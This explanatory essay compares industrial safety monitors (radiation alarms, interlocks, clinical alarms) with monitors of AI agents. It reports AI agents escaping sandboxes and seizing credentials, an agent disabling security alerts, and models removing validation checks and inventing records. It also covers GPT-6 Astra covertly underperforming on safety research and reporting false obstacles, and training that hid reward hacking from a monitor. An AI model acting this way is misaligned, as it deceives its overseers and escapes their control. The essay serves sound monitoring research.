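At these odds, experienced people come to expect false alarms, but a 1-in-54 chance of walking up to an exposed source is far too high to justify ignoring an alarm when a check takes a minute. The odds also change with the circumstances. If a jam at an irradiation plant traps the source 1 time in 100, the same monitor's alarm after a jam is real about two times in three. The Soreq operator judged the horn by its record on ordinary days, even though there had just been a jam.

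### What false alarms do to people

In September 1991, eight months after alarm ratemeters became compulsory for American radiographers, the NRC issued an information notice titled "False Alarms of Alarm Ratemeters Because of Radiofrequency Interference". Another NRC notice describes how such interference tripped a protective relay at a nuclear plant. Parts on a circuit board apparently picked up the signal from a portable radio and fed it into the relay's amplifier.

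False alarms with a recognizable cause are especially risky, because the wearer learns to explain them away. A radiographer whose alarm often sounds when somebody uses a radio may dismiss a real alarm during a radio call. Interference can also hide a fault, as at Soreq, where stray electrical pulses made a disconnected monitor appear to pass its test.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested how people respond when only some alarms are real. They told participants that 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms would be real. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that were real, and most of the others responded to nearly all or nearly none.

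If radiographers behaved this way with the monitor in the first row of the table, they would respond to about 2 percent of its alarms and so act on about 2 of the 100 exposed sources. With one-hundredth as many false alarms, they would act on about 62. If the designers had to reduce detection to 80 percent to achieve this, radiographers would still act on about 49. The experiment didn't test alarms that are almost always false, and its participants were in no danger, so these figures only illustrate how much false alarms could matter.

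Hospital staff who hear too many alarms respond more slowly and weakly, a problem hospitals call *alarm fatigue*. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive care beds in 31 days. They examined 12,671 alarms that signaled an irregular heart rhythm and judged 89 percent of them false.

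Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. On the general ward, 99 percent of the alarms about patients' condition needed no action. The more of these a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. The study was observational, so part of the delay may come from nurses being busier when more alarms sound.

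False alarms don't always lead people to ignore real ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 collision warnings at five American air traffic control centres, almost half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more real ones. They could see the aircraft on radar and often acted before the warning came. A radiographer has no such view of the source and has to take a reading to find out whether an alarm is real.

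### From ignoring to disabling

Someone who ignores one alarm may still respond to the next, but disconnecting the monitor prevents any further alarms. People usually disconnect a monitor to solve a smaller problem, as when radiographers switched off their alarms to save the battery, or Uber turned off its Volvo's own braking system to avoid radar interference. If nothing bad happens, the shortcut starts to look safe. The trick at Soreq may have been in use for three years, and managers didn't know about it.

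The Soreq operator could have known that bypassing safety systems was dangerous. Sixteen months earlier, a source rack had stuck at a similar plant in El Salvador. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in San Salvador* (1990) describes how the operator there bypassed safety systems that were already degraded and entered the radiation room with two other workers. All three developed radiation sickness.

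In a more recent case, a cobalt-60 source in an irradiator at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico stuck outside its shield in March 2024. According to an NRC inspection report attached to New Mexico Environment Department's *Request for U.S. Department of Labor Review of U.S. Air Force Failures* (2026), the site's radiation safety officer had the control panel modified to override safety interlocks and put more power through the drive. The source went back into its shield. The officer testified that he had asked for permission, but other witnesses contradicted him. When the NRC issued the report in April 2026, it treated the episode as an apparent violation but had not made a final decision.

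The bypass at Kirtland worked, but it did not fix the fault. Pieces of a broken metal ring were lodged beside the source, but the Air Force blamed a loose cable in its first analysis. The source stuck again in April, and retrieving it took until October and required several robots and a crowbar.

### When a good monitor makes the operator check less

A monitor that is nearly always right creates the opposite problem, because people start to leave the checking to it. *Automation complacency* is paying too little attention to a system because it usually works. *Automation bias* is the related tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself.

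*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The system missed some faults, which participants were supposed to catch. They caught 33 percent of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. People who had only the engine gauges to watch did not show this drop in detection, which suggests that the others were giving their limited attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

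*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid in another flight simulation. When the aid failed to announce an event, people who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people without it facing the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

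Those figures allow a rough estimate of how good such an aid must be. People without it missed 3 percent of events, and people with it missed 41 percent of the events it didn't announce. If they respond to everything that the aid does announce, they are better off with it only when

share not announced × 41 percent < 3 percent

The aid therefore has to flag at least 93 percent of events to do more good than harm, and an even higher share once the harm from its wrong instructions is included.

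Professionals show the same bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

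In *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review* (2012), Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt pooled studies of computer advice to clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. This effect is much smaller than the one in the mammography study, so the size of the bias depends on the task and on how easily people can check the advice.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki have objected that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several jobs should look less often at the part that seldom fails, and will then sometimes miss a failure even if they divide their attention perfectly. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that people looked less often than they should have. This is a fair criticism of the word "complacency", but people still check less when an employer adds a monitor, whether or not checking less is reasonable.

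In radiography, complaints at the Houston workshop suggested that people who rely on a monitor may neglect the survey. People can also rely too much on a survey meter. According to RELIR, the crew whose source came off its cable near the camera trusted the falling reading at the crank until their next radiographs came out blank.

### Sagan's argument against adding more safeguards

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that extra safeguards can make a system less safe overall. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which is about guarding nuclear sites, he gives three reasons.

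Sagan's first reason is that a new safeguard can create a new way to fail. For example, any extra guard might help a thief. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of 10 has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, and a force of 50 about a 5 percent chance. Sagan's second reason is *social shirking*, his term for what psychologists call social loafing. He calls the third *overcompensation*, in which managers who feel protected by a backup run the system faster or closer to its limits.

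Sagan's earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), contains an example of the first problem. During the Cold War, the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the cause was a Soviet attack or a broken communications link. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but if there had been one, or if the aircraft had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack, which is the mistake the monitoring flight was meant to prevent.

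Researchers who study organizations with unusually good safety records have defended redundancy. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts observed US aircraft carriers and found that many people follow each landing over several radio channels, which helps them catch one another's mistakes. In a 1994 reply to Sagan's book, La Porte objected that his group had described how such organizations work and never promised that they would avoid every accident. The carrier study shows that overlapping checks can exist without obvious shirking, but it did not include carriers without the overlap for comparison.

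There is also evidence against overcompensation as a general rule. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2003 study of American seat belt laws, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that belt use reduced deaths, with no significant sign that belted drivers became more careless. Some monitors also act when the operator is unable to shirk, as when Auto GCAS takes over from a pilot who has passed out.

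Whether Sagan is right about a particular monitor depends on how much it catches. If the monitor misses a share q of the dangers that the operator misses, it does more harm than good only when the operator misses more than 1/q times as many dangers as before. A monitor that misses 1 in 50 is worth having unless the operator misses more than 50 times as many. For a monitor that misses two-thirds, as the second nurse did in Westbrook's trial, the threshold is only 1.5 times as many. Sagan's warning therefore applies mainly to weak monitors that people believe to be strong. The calculation leaves out any new dangers that the monitor creates, such as a bomber overhead.

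### Remedies

Reducing false alarms is the remedy with the clearest support. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Deborah Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes a project at a Boston hospital. Staff changed the heart monitors' default limits and stopped them sounding for conditions that nobody acted on, and audible alarms fell by 89 percent. Much of the noise was therefore avoidable, but the drop does not prove that nurses respond better to the alarms that remain.

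Practice with a system's failures reduces over-reliance more than warnings do. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the computer get a diagnosis wrong during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it could. Some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis when the computer later gave one.

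Operators also stay more alert if they sometimes do the job themselves. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy gave some participants ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a simulated flight. Those participants later caught more of the automatic system's failures than people who had never taken over.

Another method is to add artificial dangers, because people often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Partly for this reason, airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see.

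In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, holding people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. In a related study, two-person crews made about as many automation bias errors as individuals.

After the two radiation accidents, regulators and manufacturers concentrated on measuring the danger directly. The NRC asked users of the Omnitron machine to survey every patient with a separate instrument before the patient left the shielded room, whatever the wall monitor showed. Medtech Insight reported that Omnitron planned to build a radiation detector into the machine to check that the source had returned. For new irradiators, the supplier of the Soreq plant replaced the switch on the hoist with one that the rack presses when it is under water. These changes address what went wrong, but nobody has measured how many accidents they have prevented.

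Designers can also make a monitor harder to disable. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Radiation Monitoring Device* requires a monitor for rooms where a radioactive source treats patients from outside the body. People must be able to see the monitor before they enter, and it must have a backup power supply separate from the treatment machine's. If the backup is a battery, the monitor can keep working when someone unplugs it, as the technologist did in Indiana.

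At Soreq, the supplier designed a new circuit board that responded only to pulses from the detector tubes, so the key trick no longer worked. The company also added a second radiation monitor with its own circuits, gave operators personal alarms and required another person to be present whenever someone entered the room. But the operators had invented the trick because ageing tubes made the monitor fail its test. The manufacturer already recommended maintenance checks that would have revealed the loss of sensitivity, and staff could have corrected it by adjusting the monitor or, later, replacing the tubes.

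## How well do monitors of AI agents work today?

Monitors of AI agents can detect some break-outs within minutes, but in 2026 they mostly missed an agent that quietly did less work than it could have. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's descriptions of how it monitors its own agents. OpenAI has published figures on how much activity its monitors cover and how fast some alerts came, but much less on how often the monitors miss real misbehaviour.

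### Who checks an agent, and when

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find out why its nightly backup keeps failing. The agent reads files, runs commands, and writes out its reasoning in ordinary language as it goes. It concludes that the disk is full and makes room by deleting a folder of old backups, which held the only copy of last year's accounts. It then reports that the problem is fixed.

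| Monitor | What it observes | What it could do here | Can it stop the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own review | Everything the agent has read and done | Reconsider whether the folder is spare | Yes, if the review comes first |
| A second model | Commands and results, often the written reasoning too | Notice that nobody asked for a deletion | Only if the agent has to wait for its verdict |
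| Fixed rules | Each command, file or network connection | Block deletions in the backup folder | Yes, if somebody wrote a rule for this case |
| A person | Usually what another monitor has flagged | Ask the accounts department | Only if the agent has to wait for approval |

The agent's own review is a self-check that starts from the same belief that led to the deletion. A second model can be an independent monitor, but if it reads the same files, a misleading note could fool both models. A fixed rule works like an interlock, but it covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated. A person can find out things that aren't in any file, but can't read every command of an agent that works all night.

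Many second-model monitors read an agent's actions only after it has taken them. OpenAI runs one for developers who build on its models. It is meant to detect *misalignment*, which is behaviour that the company doesn't intend, such as deceiving users or acting without permission. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns these developers that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo the action. In March 2026, the monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. An alert at that point would be too late for the accounts and would count as a miss, but it could be early enough for a break-in that takes two days.

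### Four layers, but not four chances

By October, OpenAI had a larger system, which it describes in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four layers, followed by a human response. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, explains what each layer does:

- Layer 0 consists of *activation probes*, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
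- Layer 1 is a second model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the first agent's whole history and run code to work out what happened.
- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The network logs are valuable because they come from a different source than the agent's transcript. If the transcript is incomplete or misleading, the logs may still show that the agent contacted an outside server.

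In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes its safeguards as defence in depth, in which other protections help if one fails. That is a fair description of a monitor and a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from other systems, because the monitor can raise an alarm when the sandbox leaks. The layers inside the monitor work differently, because each one mostly examines what the previous one passed on. In an invented example, the probes flag 95 percent of real cases, and the reviewer and the investigator each confirm 90 percent of what reaches them:

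0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77

23 percent of real cases never reach a person, although no single layer misses more than 10 percent. Another confirming layer would remove more false alarms, but it could only lower the share of real cases that reach a person.

OpenAI partly makes up for this by sending the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes did not flag. For a single event the sample offers little protection, since a dangerous act that the probes miss has a 1 in 20 chance of review. It works better for habits. If an agent repeats the same kind of misbehaviour 59 times and the probes miss it each time, the chance that at least one instance lands in the sample is

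1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95 percent

The sample can also be used to estimate how many real cases the probes miss. If the probes flag 90 real cases in a month and the reviewer finds 2 more in the sample, which covers a twentieth of the unflagged activity, then the probes missed about 40 cases out of 130, or 31 percent. An estimate based on two cases is very uncertain, and the true number missed could plausibly be 10 or 100. The estimate also leaves out any cases the reviewer misses. Even so, radiography has no comparable sample of the occasions when no alarm sounded.

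According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer directly checks internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and *reinforcement learning* of the most advanced models, without probes screening the work first. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

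### Activity that nobody was monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a research model it used only internally when agents running on the model got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside a tool for distributing software, and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They obtained login credentials there and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for these tests, so the monitors could not have detected any of this, however good they were.

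A monitor's overall miss rate therefore depends on its coverage as well as its accuracy:

P(monitor misses) = 1 − coverage × detection rate

Coverage here means the share of misbehaviour that happens where a monitor is running. A monitor that covers 90 percent of misbehaviour and detects 95 percent of the misbehaviour it covers misses 14.5 percent overall. Using the share of all activity instead can be badly misleading. If the unmonitored tenth of a company's activity contains half of the misbehaviour, the same monitor misses 52.5 percent. This could happen if the unmonitored activity includes hacking tests, for example, because they ask agents to break into systems.

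OpenAI has since widened its coverage. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model it released in 2026, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model has tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most of the work done by somewhat weaker models. OpenAI has been less specific about use by customers. In November, it said it monitored "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal one that uses tools.

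The new system caught a real escape in September. A model in training used a misconfigured DNS service, which normally translates web addresses, to reach the internet from a sandbox that should have been sealed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. The monitors worked as a backstop because the configuration mistake that broke the sandbox did not affect them.

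OpenAI also replayed the July incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. The replay suggests that switching on the monitors would have made a large difference, provided someone acted on the alert. It is weaker evidence than the September escape, though, because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring system in response to the July incident.

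The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring during a review last summer, and OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its working safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

An agent can also reduce monitoring coverage by misunderstanding an instruction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Even when an agent intends no harm, an alert it has disabled can't warn anyone about its later mistakes.

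### What the alert counts leave out

OpenAI's March figures come from ordinary internal use. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that needed human review, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for sophisticated misbehaviour such as sustained scheming. According to LLMBase, the monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported through formal channels, and some they had not reported.

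These figures don't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate. To calculate a false alarm rate from the 1,000 alerts, OpenAI would need to separate the staff tests from the rest, publish how many of the remaining alerts were real, and count the harmless conversations that triggered no alert. The monitor may have raised no top-level alerts because no agent schemed, or because it failed to recognize scheming that did occur.

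The match with employee reports doesn't show that the monitor catches most misbehaviour. Suppose that agents misbehave 100 times, obviously in 40 cases and subtly in 60. Employees report 10 of the obvious cases, and the monitor flags all 40. The monitor has caught everything that employees reported but missed 60 percent of the misbehaviour. Employee reports can test a monitor properly only if employees notice different things from those the monitor flags, as they had by August.

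Another way to find what monitors miss is to provoke misbehaviour in tests. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to vary a task until a model misbehaves. The company can then test whether its safeguards would detect the behaviour. So far the auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

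The weakness of staged demands is that models may recognize a test. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what the evaluators wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they recognize a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a test can help a company choose between two models even if it misestimates how often each respects warnings.

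### The work that Astra left undone

On August 20, 2026, OpenAI learned of a problem with GPT-6 Astra. Researchers using it for safety work found that it added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. A project to evaluate sabotage by AI models was stuck for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI reported on November 4 that in most sessions where Astra behaved this way, the misalignment monitors did not flag it and Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*).

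To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Each task had a hidden list of items to complete. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items in the safety versions and 16 percent in the capabilities versions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, completed essentially the same share in both.

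OpenAI then removed some runs from the comparison to see what accounted for the gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from a Chinese technology news site, gives the results:

| Runs left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

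Removing the runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help closed only 0.3 points, or about 6 percent, of the 5-point gap that remained after accounting for open refusals. Removing every run that expressed any ethical doubt closed about 85 percent. A monitor reading the reasoning would therefore have a clue to look for, but a much weaker one than a stated decision to withhold help.

Acting on that clue would create a lot of work for human reviewers. In employees' everyday use of Codex, 7.9 percent of Astra's reasoning on safety-related work expressed ethical doubt, and in 0.25 percent of safety requests it stated a decision to withhold help without telling the user. A monitor that flagged all doubt would therefore send people roughly 30 times as many cases as one that flagged only stated decisions, and nobody knows in how many of those cases Astra actually withheld help. OpenAI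 treats the 0.25 percent as a possible lower bound, because most of the gap in its experiment came from runs with no stated decision. For capabilities research, the corresponding figures were 2.9 and 0.11 percent.

This kind of failure is hard for any monitor that looks for bad actions, because the problem is an action the agent didn't take. If an agent reports that a library won't install, the transcript looks much the same whether the obstacle is real or the agent gave up early. In one case OpenAI describes, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. A monitor could catch the omission by comparing the request with the exported file. Catching an invented obstacle is harder and may require a second attempt at the job, which is in effect what the researcher did by switching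 models. Repeating every task would be a strong check but would about double the cost.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or strategically hold back safety research. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Many of these tasks look harmful, such as training a model to evade monitors, and telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI couldn't rule out motives that Astra didn't express in its reasoning. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, replied that a well-aligned model would simply tell the user that it didn't want to help. The disagreement matters for predicting what Astra might do next, but it made little difference to the researcher who received a false report, because a workable idea could look like a dead end under either explanation.

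The training may have rewarded the concealment. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, IT之家 reports. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training scored quietly withholding work higher than openly refusing or doing the whole job. OpenAI hasn't established that this grader was the cause. A set of training examples may also be a cause, because the gap disappeared when researchers subtracted the examples' effect from the finished model.

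### What happens when training punishes the admission

Google's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives a clearer example of training that makes a monitor's job harder. It analyzes an older, small training run that was not part of any model Google released. The run had a penalty for *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score without doing the task properly, and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

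Results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) show that words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before.

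These figures allow a rough estimate of what a monitor would have seen if it relied on the model's own admissions. The estimate assumes that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the telltale features:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The monitor would have shown about 10 percent fewer shortcuts while the actual number rose by a quarter. If it had counted hacking-related words instead, it would have shown an improvement of 61 percent. Someone overseeing the run could easily have concluded that the penalty was working.

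The monitor's miss rate rose because the model changed, as if radiation sources had gradually become harder for an alarm to detect. The monitor's software would have stayed the same, so a test on old transcripts would still have given a good result. A company that retrains its agents every few months has to measure its monitors' miss rates again each time.

A model can misbehave less often than another and still be harder to monitor when it does. OpenAI found in its safety overview of Astra that the model was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, but could evade monitors of its reasoning when researchers told it to. Monitors would then have fewer violations to catch but might miss a larger share of them, so these results don't settle whether more harm gets through.

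### Do models make the same mistakes?

The obvious choice of monitor for a company's agent is another of the company's own models. OpenAI's March monitor, for example, was a version of its GPT-5.4 Thinking model that read the work of OpenAI's coding agents. But the two models may have learned the same things and so miss the same problems.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They found that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and that mistakes were becoming more alike as models grew more capable. If that trend continues, each new generation of monitors will be better on average, but will improve less than its accuracy suggests on the cases that the agent gets wrong.

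Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying a monitor from a competitor of the agent's developer may therefore do less to prevent shared errors than one would hope.

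*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) collects similar evidence from computer security, where companies now use AI models to write software, defend it and look for its flaws. In one study of about 331,000 programs from nine models, at least 62 percent had security vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same errors. Another study found that models recognize their own writing and rate it more highly. Ghanem also cites a second 2026 replication of Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, which, like the one by Ron and colleagues, found substantial shared failure.

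Most of these results concern models answering questions or writing programs, which are different tasks from monitoring. A model that would itself have deleted the backup folder may still recognize the deletion as a mistake when reading about it afterwards, just as people often see errors in others' work that they would have made themselves. But if the agent deleted the folder because it misread a file name, a similar model could well misread the name too. Ghanem treats the claim that models from a common origin fail together across writing, defending and testing as a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly.

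### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem proposes a way to measure it. The *coincident-failure ratio*, written ρ (rho), compares the flaws that get past both an agent and its monitor with the number to expect if the two failed independently:

ρ = share of tasks with a flaw that escapes ÷ (agent's flaw rate × monitor's miss rate)

The monitor's miss rate in this formula comes from testing it on flaws that people planted without using the agent. A ratio of 1 means that the agent and the monitor fail independently, and a higher ratio means that they tend to fail together. The ratio can be below 1 if the monitor is especially good at catching the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

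Suppose that an agent writes 1,000 small programs and puts a serious flaw in 100 of them. The monitor misses 20 percent of planted flaws, so independence predicts that 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent of the programs, or 20, will have a flaw that escapes. In fact 50 do:

ρ = 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 2.5

An easier way to get the same number, 2.5, is to divide the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own flaws (50 percent) by its miss rate on planted flaws (20 percent). The same calculation gives a ratio of about 2 for the pairs of nurses in Westbrook's trial.

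The company in the example could also buy a different monitor, B, that does worse on planted flaws but has less in common with the agent.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws missed | 20% | 30% |
| Agent's own flaws missed | 50% | 33% |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Escaped flaws per 1,000 programs | 50 | 33 |

Monitor A would rank first on an ordinary benchmark, yet Monitor B lets through a third fewer flaws. The ratio explains why, but a buyer shouldn't rely on it alone, because a monitor that misses 90 percent of both planted flaws and the agent's own has a perfect ratio of 1 and is nearly useless. The ratio's maximum also varies by monitor, because no monitor can miss more than all of the agent's flaws. The maximum is 5 for Monitor A but only 1.25 for a monitor that misses 80 percent of planted flaws.

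The planted flaws must be about as hard to spot as the agent's own, and achieving this is the most difficult part of the method. If the planted flaws are blatant, the monitor will find nearly all of them, and the ratio will be high even if the two models share no blind spots. One remedy is to take the flaws from several unrelated models and human programmers, and to compare how often independent experts find each kind.

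Fairly small tests can detect strong dependence. With 100 of the agent's flaws and 100 planted ones, a measured ratio of 2.5 has a 95 percent confidence range of about 1.6 to 3.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Finding the agent's own flaws takes more work, because somebody has to examine the programs without relying on the monitor.

Ghanem also lists what an agent and its monitor can share, including training data, the model they descend from, training procedure, tools and instructions. Getting the monitor from a different supplier changes some of these, but two suppliers may have trained on much the same public text. A check that isn't a language model differs more from the agent. In the backup example, a short program could compare the list of files before and after the agent's work and report anything that had disappeared. It would find the missing accounts however confident the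 agent was that the folder was spare. But if the company had asked for a backup of the wrong folder, the program would report no problem, and so might every model that checked the work against the request.

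## When does the comparison with AI agents hold, and when does it fail?

The lessons from industry apply best when a monitor can check something the agent doesn't control, such as a bank transfer or a network connection. They are least useful when the monitor has to rely on what the agent writes about its own work, or when the company uses the monitor's verdicts to train the agent.

### The argument for copying industry

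Radiographers sometimes skip radiation surveys, nurses sign for doses they haven't recalculated, and pilots pass out. People who want industrial safeguards for AI agents argue that the comparison holds if agents, like every other kind of operator, sometimes skip a check or get one wrong. They say this is enough reason to monitor agents independently, even if agents are unlike radiographers in every other way.

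Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues from safety-critical industries, where detecting failures early can reduce harm. It recommends the most reliable monitoring for agents when the stakes are high, their powers are wide and their actions, such as financial transfers, are hard to undo. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) points to aviation, where manufacturers can't certify their own aircraft, and to financial auditing, where outsiders check a company's accounts because the company has reasons to make them look better than they are. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys researchers who draw on the regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance to make AI safer within a country, and describes them as quite optimistic.

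Some people who build or sell AI systems make a more practical version of the argument. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Gregor Stewart of the security company SentinelOne expects techniques from safety-critical technology to return in everyday programming, because agents now write more code than people can check. Elena Kvochko of Trustguard AI compares the arrangement to a newsroom where one agent writes and another edits, and insists that the editor be a separate AI system.

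Those who doubt the comparison mostly accept that AI agents need monitoring, but don't think the designs used in other hazardous work are enough. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a study of how governments have handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that each offers only partial lessons for AI.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined an argument that relies heavily on the comparison with people. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). One premise was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill at hiding.

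Barrett and colleagues replied that AI systems act faster and on a larger scale than employees, are more likely to make the same mistake in many places at once, and can produce more work than people can review. They also doubted the premise about people. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, without anyone having to hide anything.

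Another objection is that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, answer that restrictions work only against failures that somebody predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. They have a point, but restrictions and monitors overlap. A cap on payments is both a restriction and a monitor that can stop the agent, as an interlock does.

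### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays about 1,000 invoices a month. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order, instructs the bank to pay and writes a short explanation. A second model reads the explanation and can block the payment.

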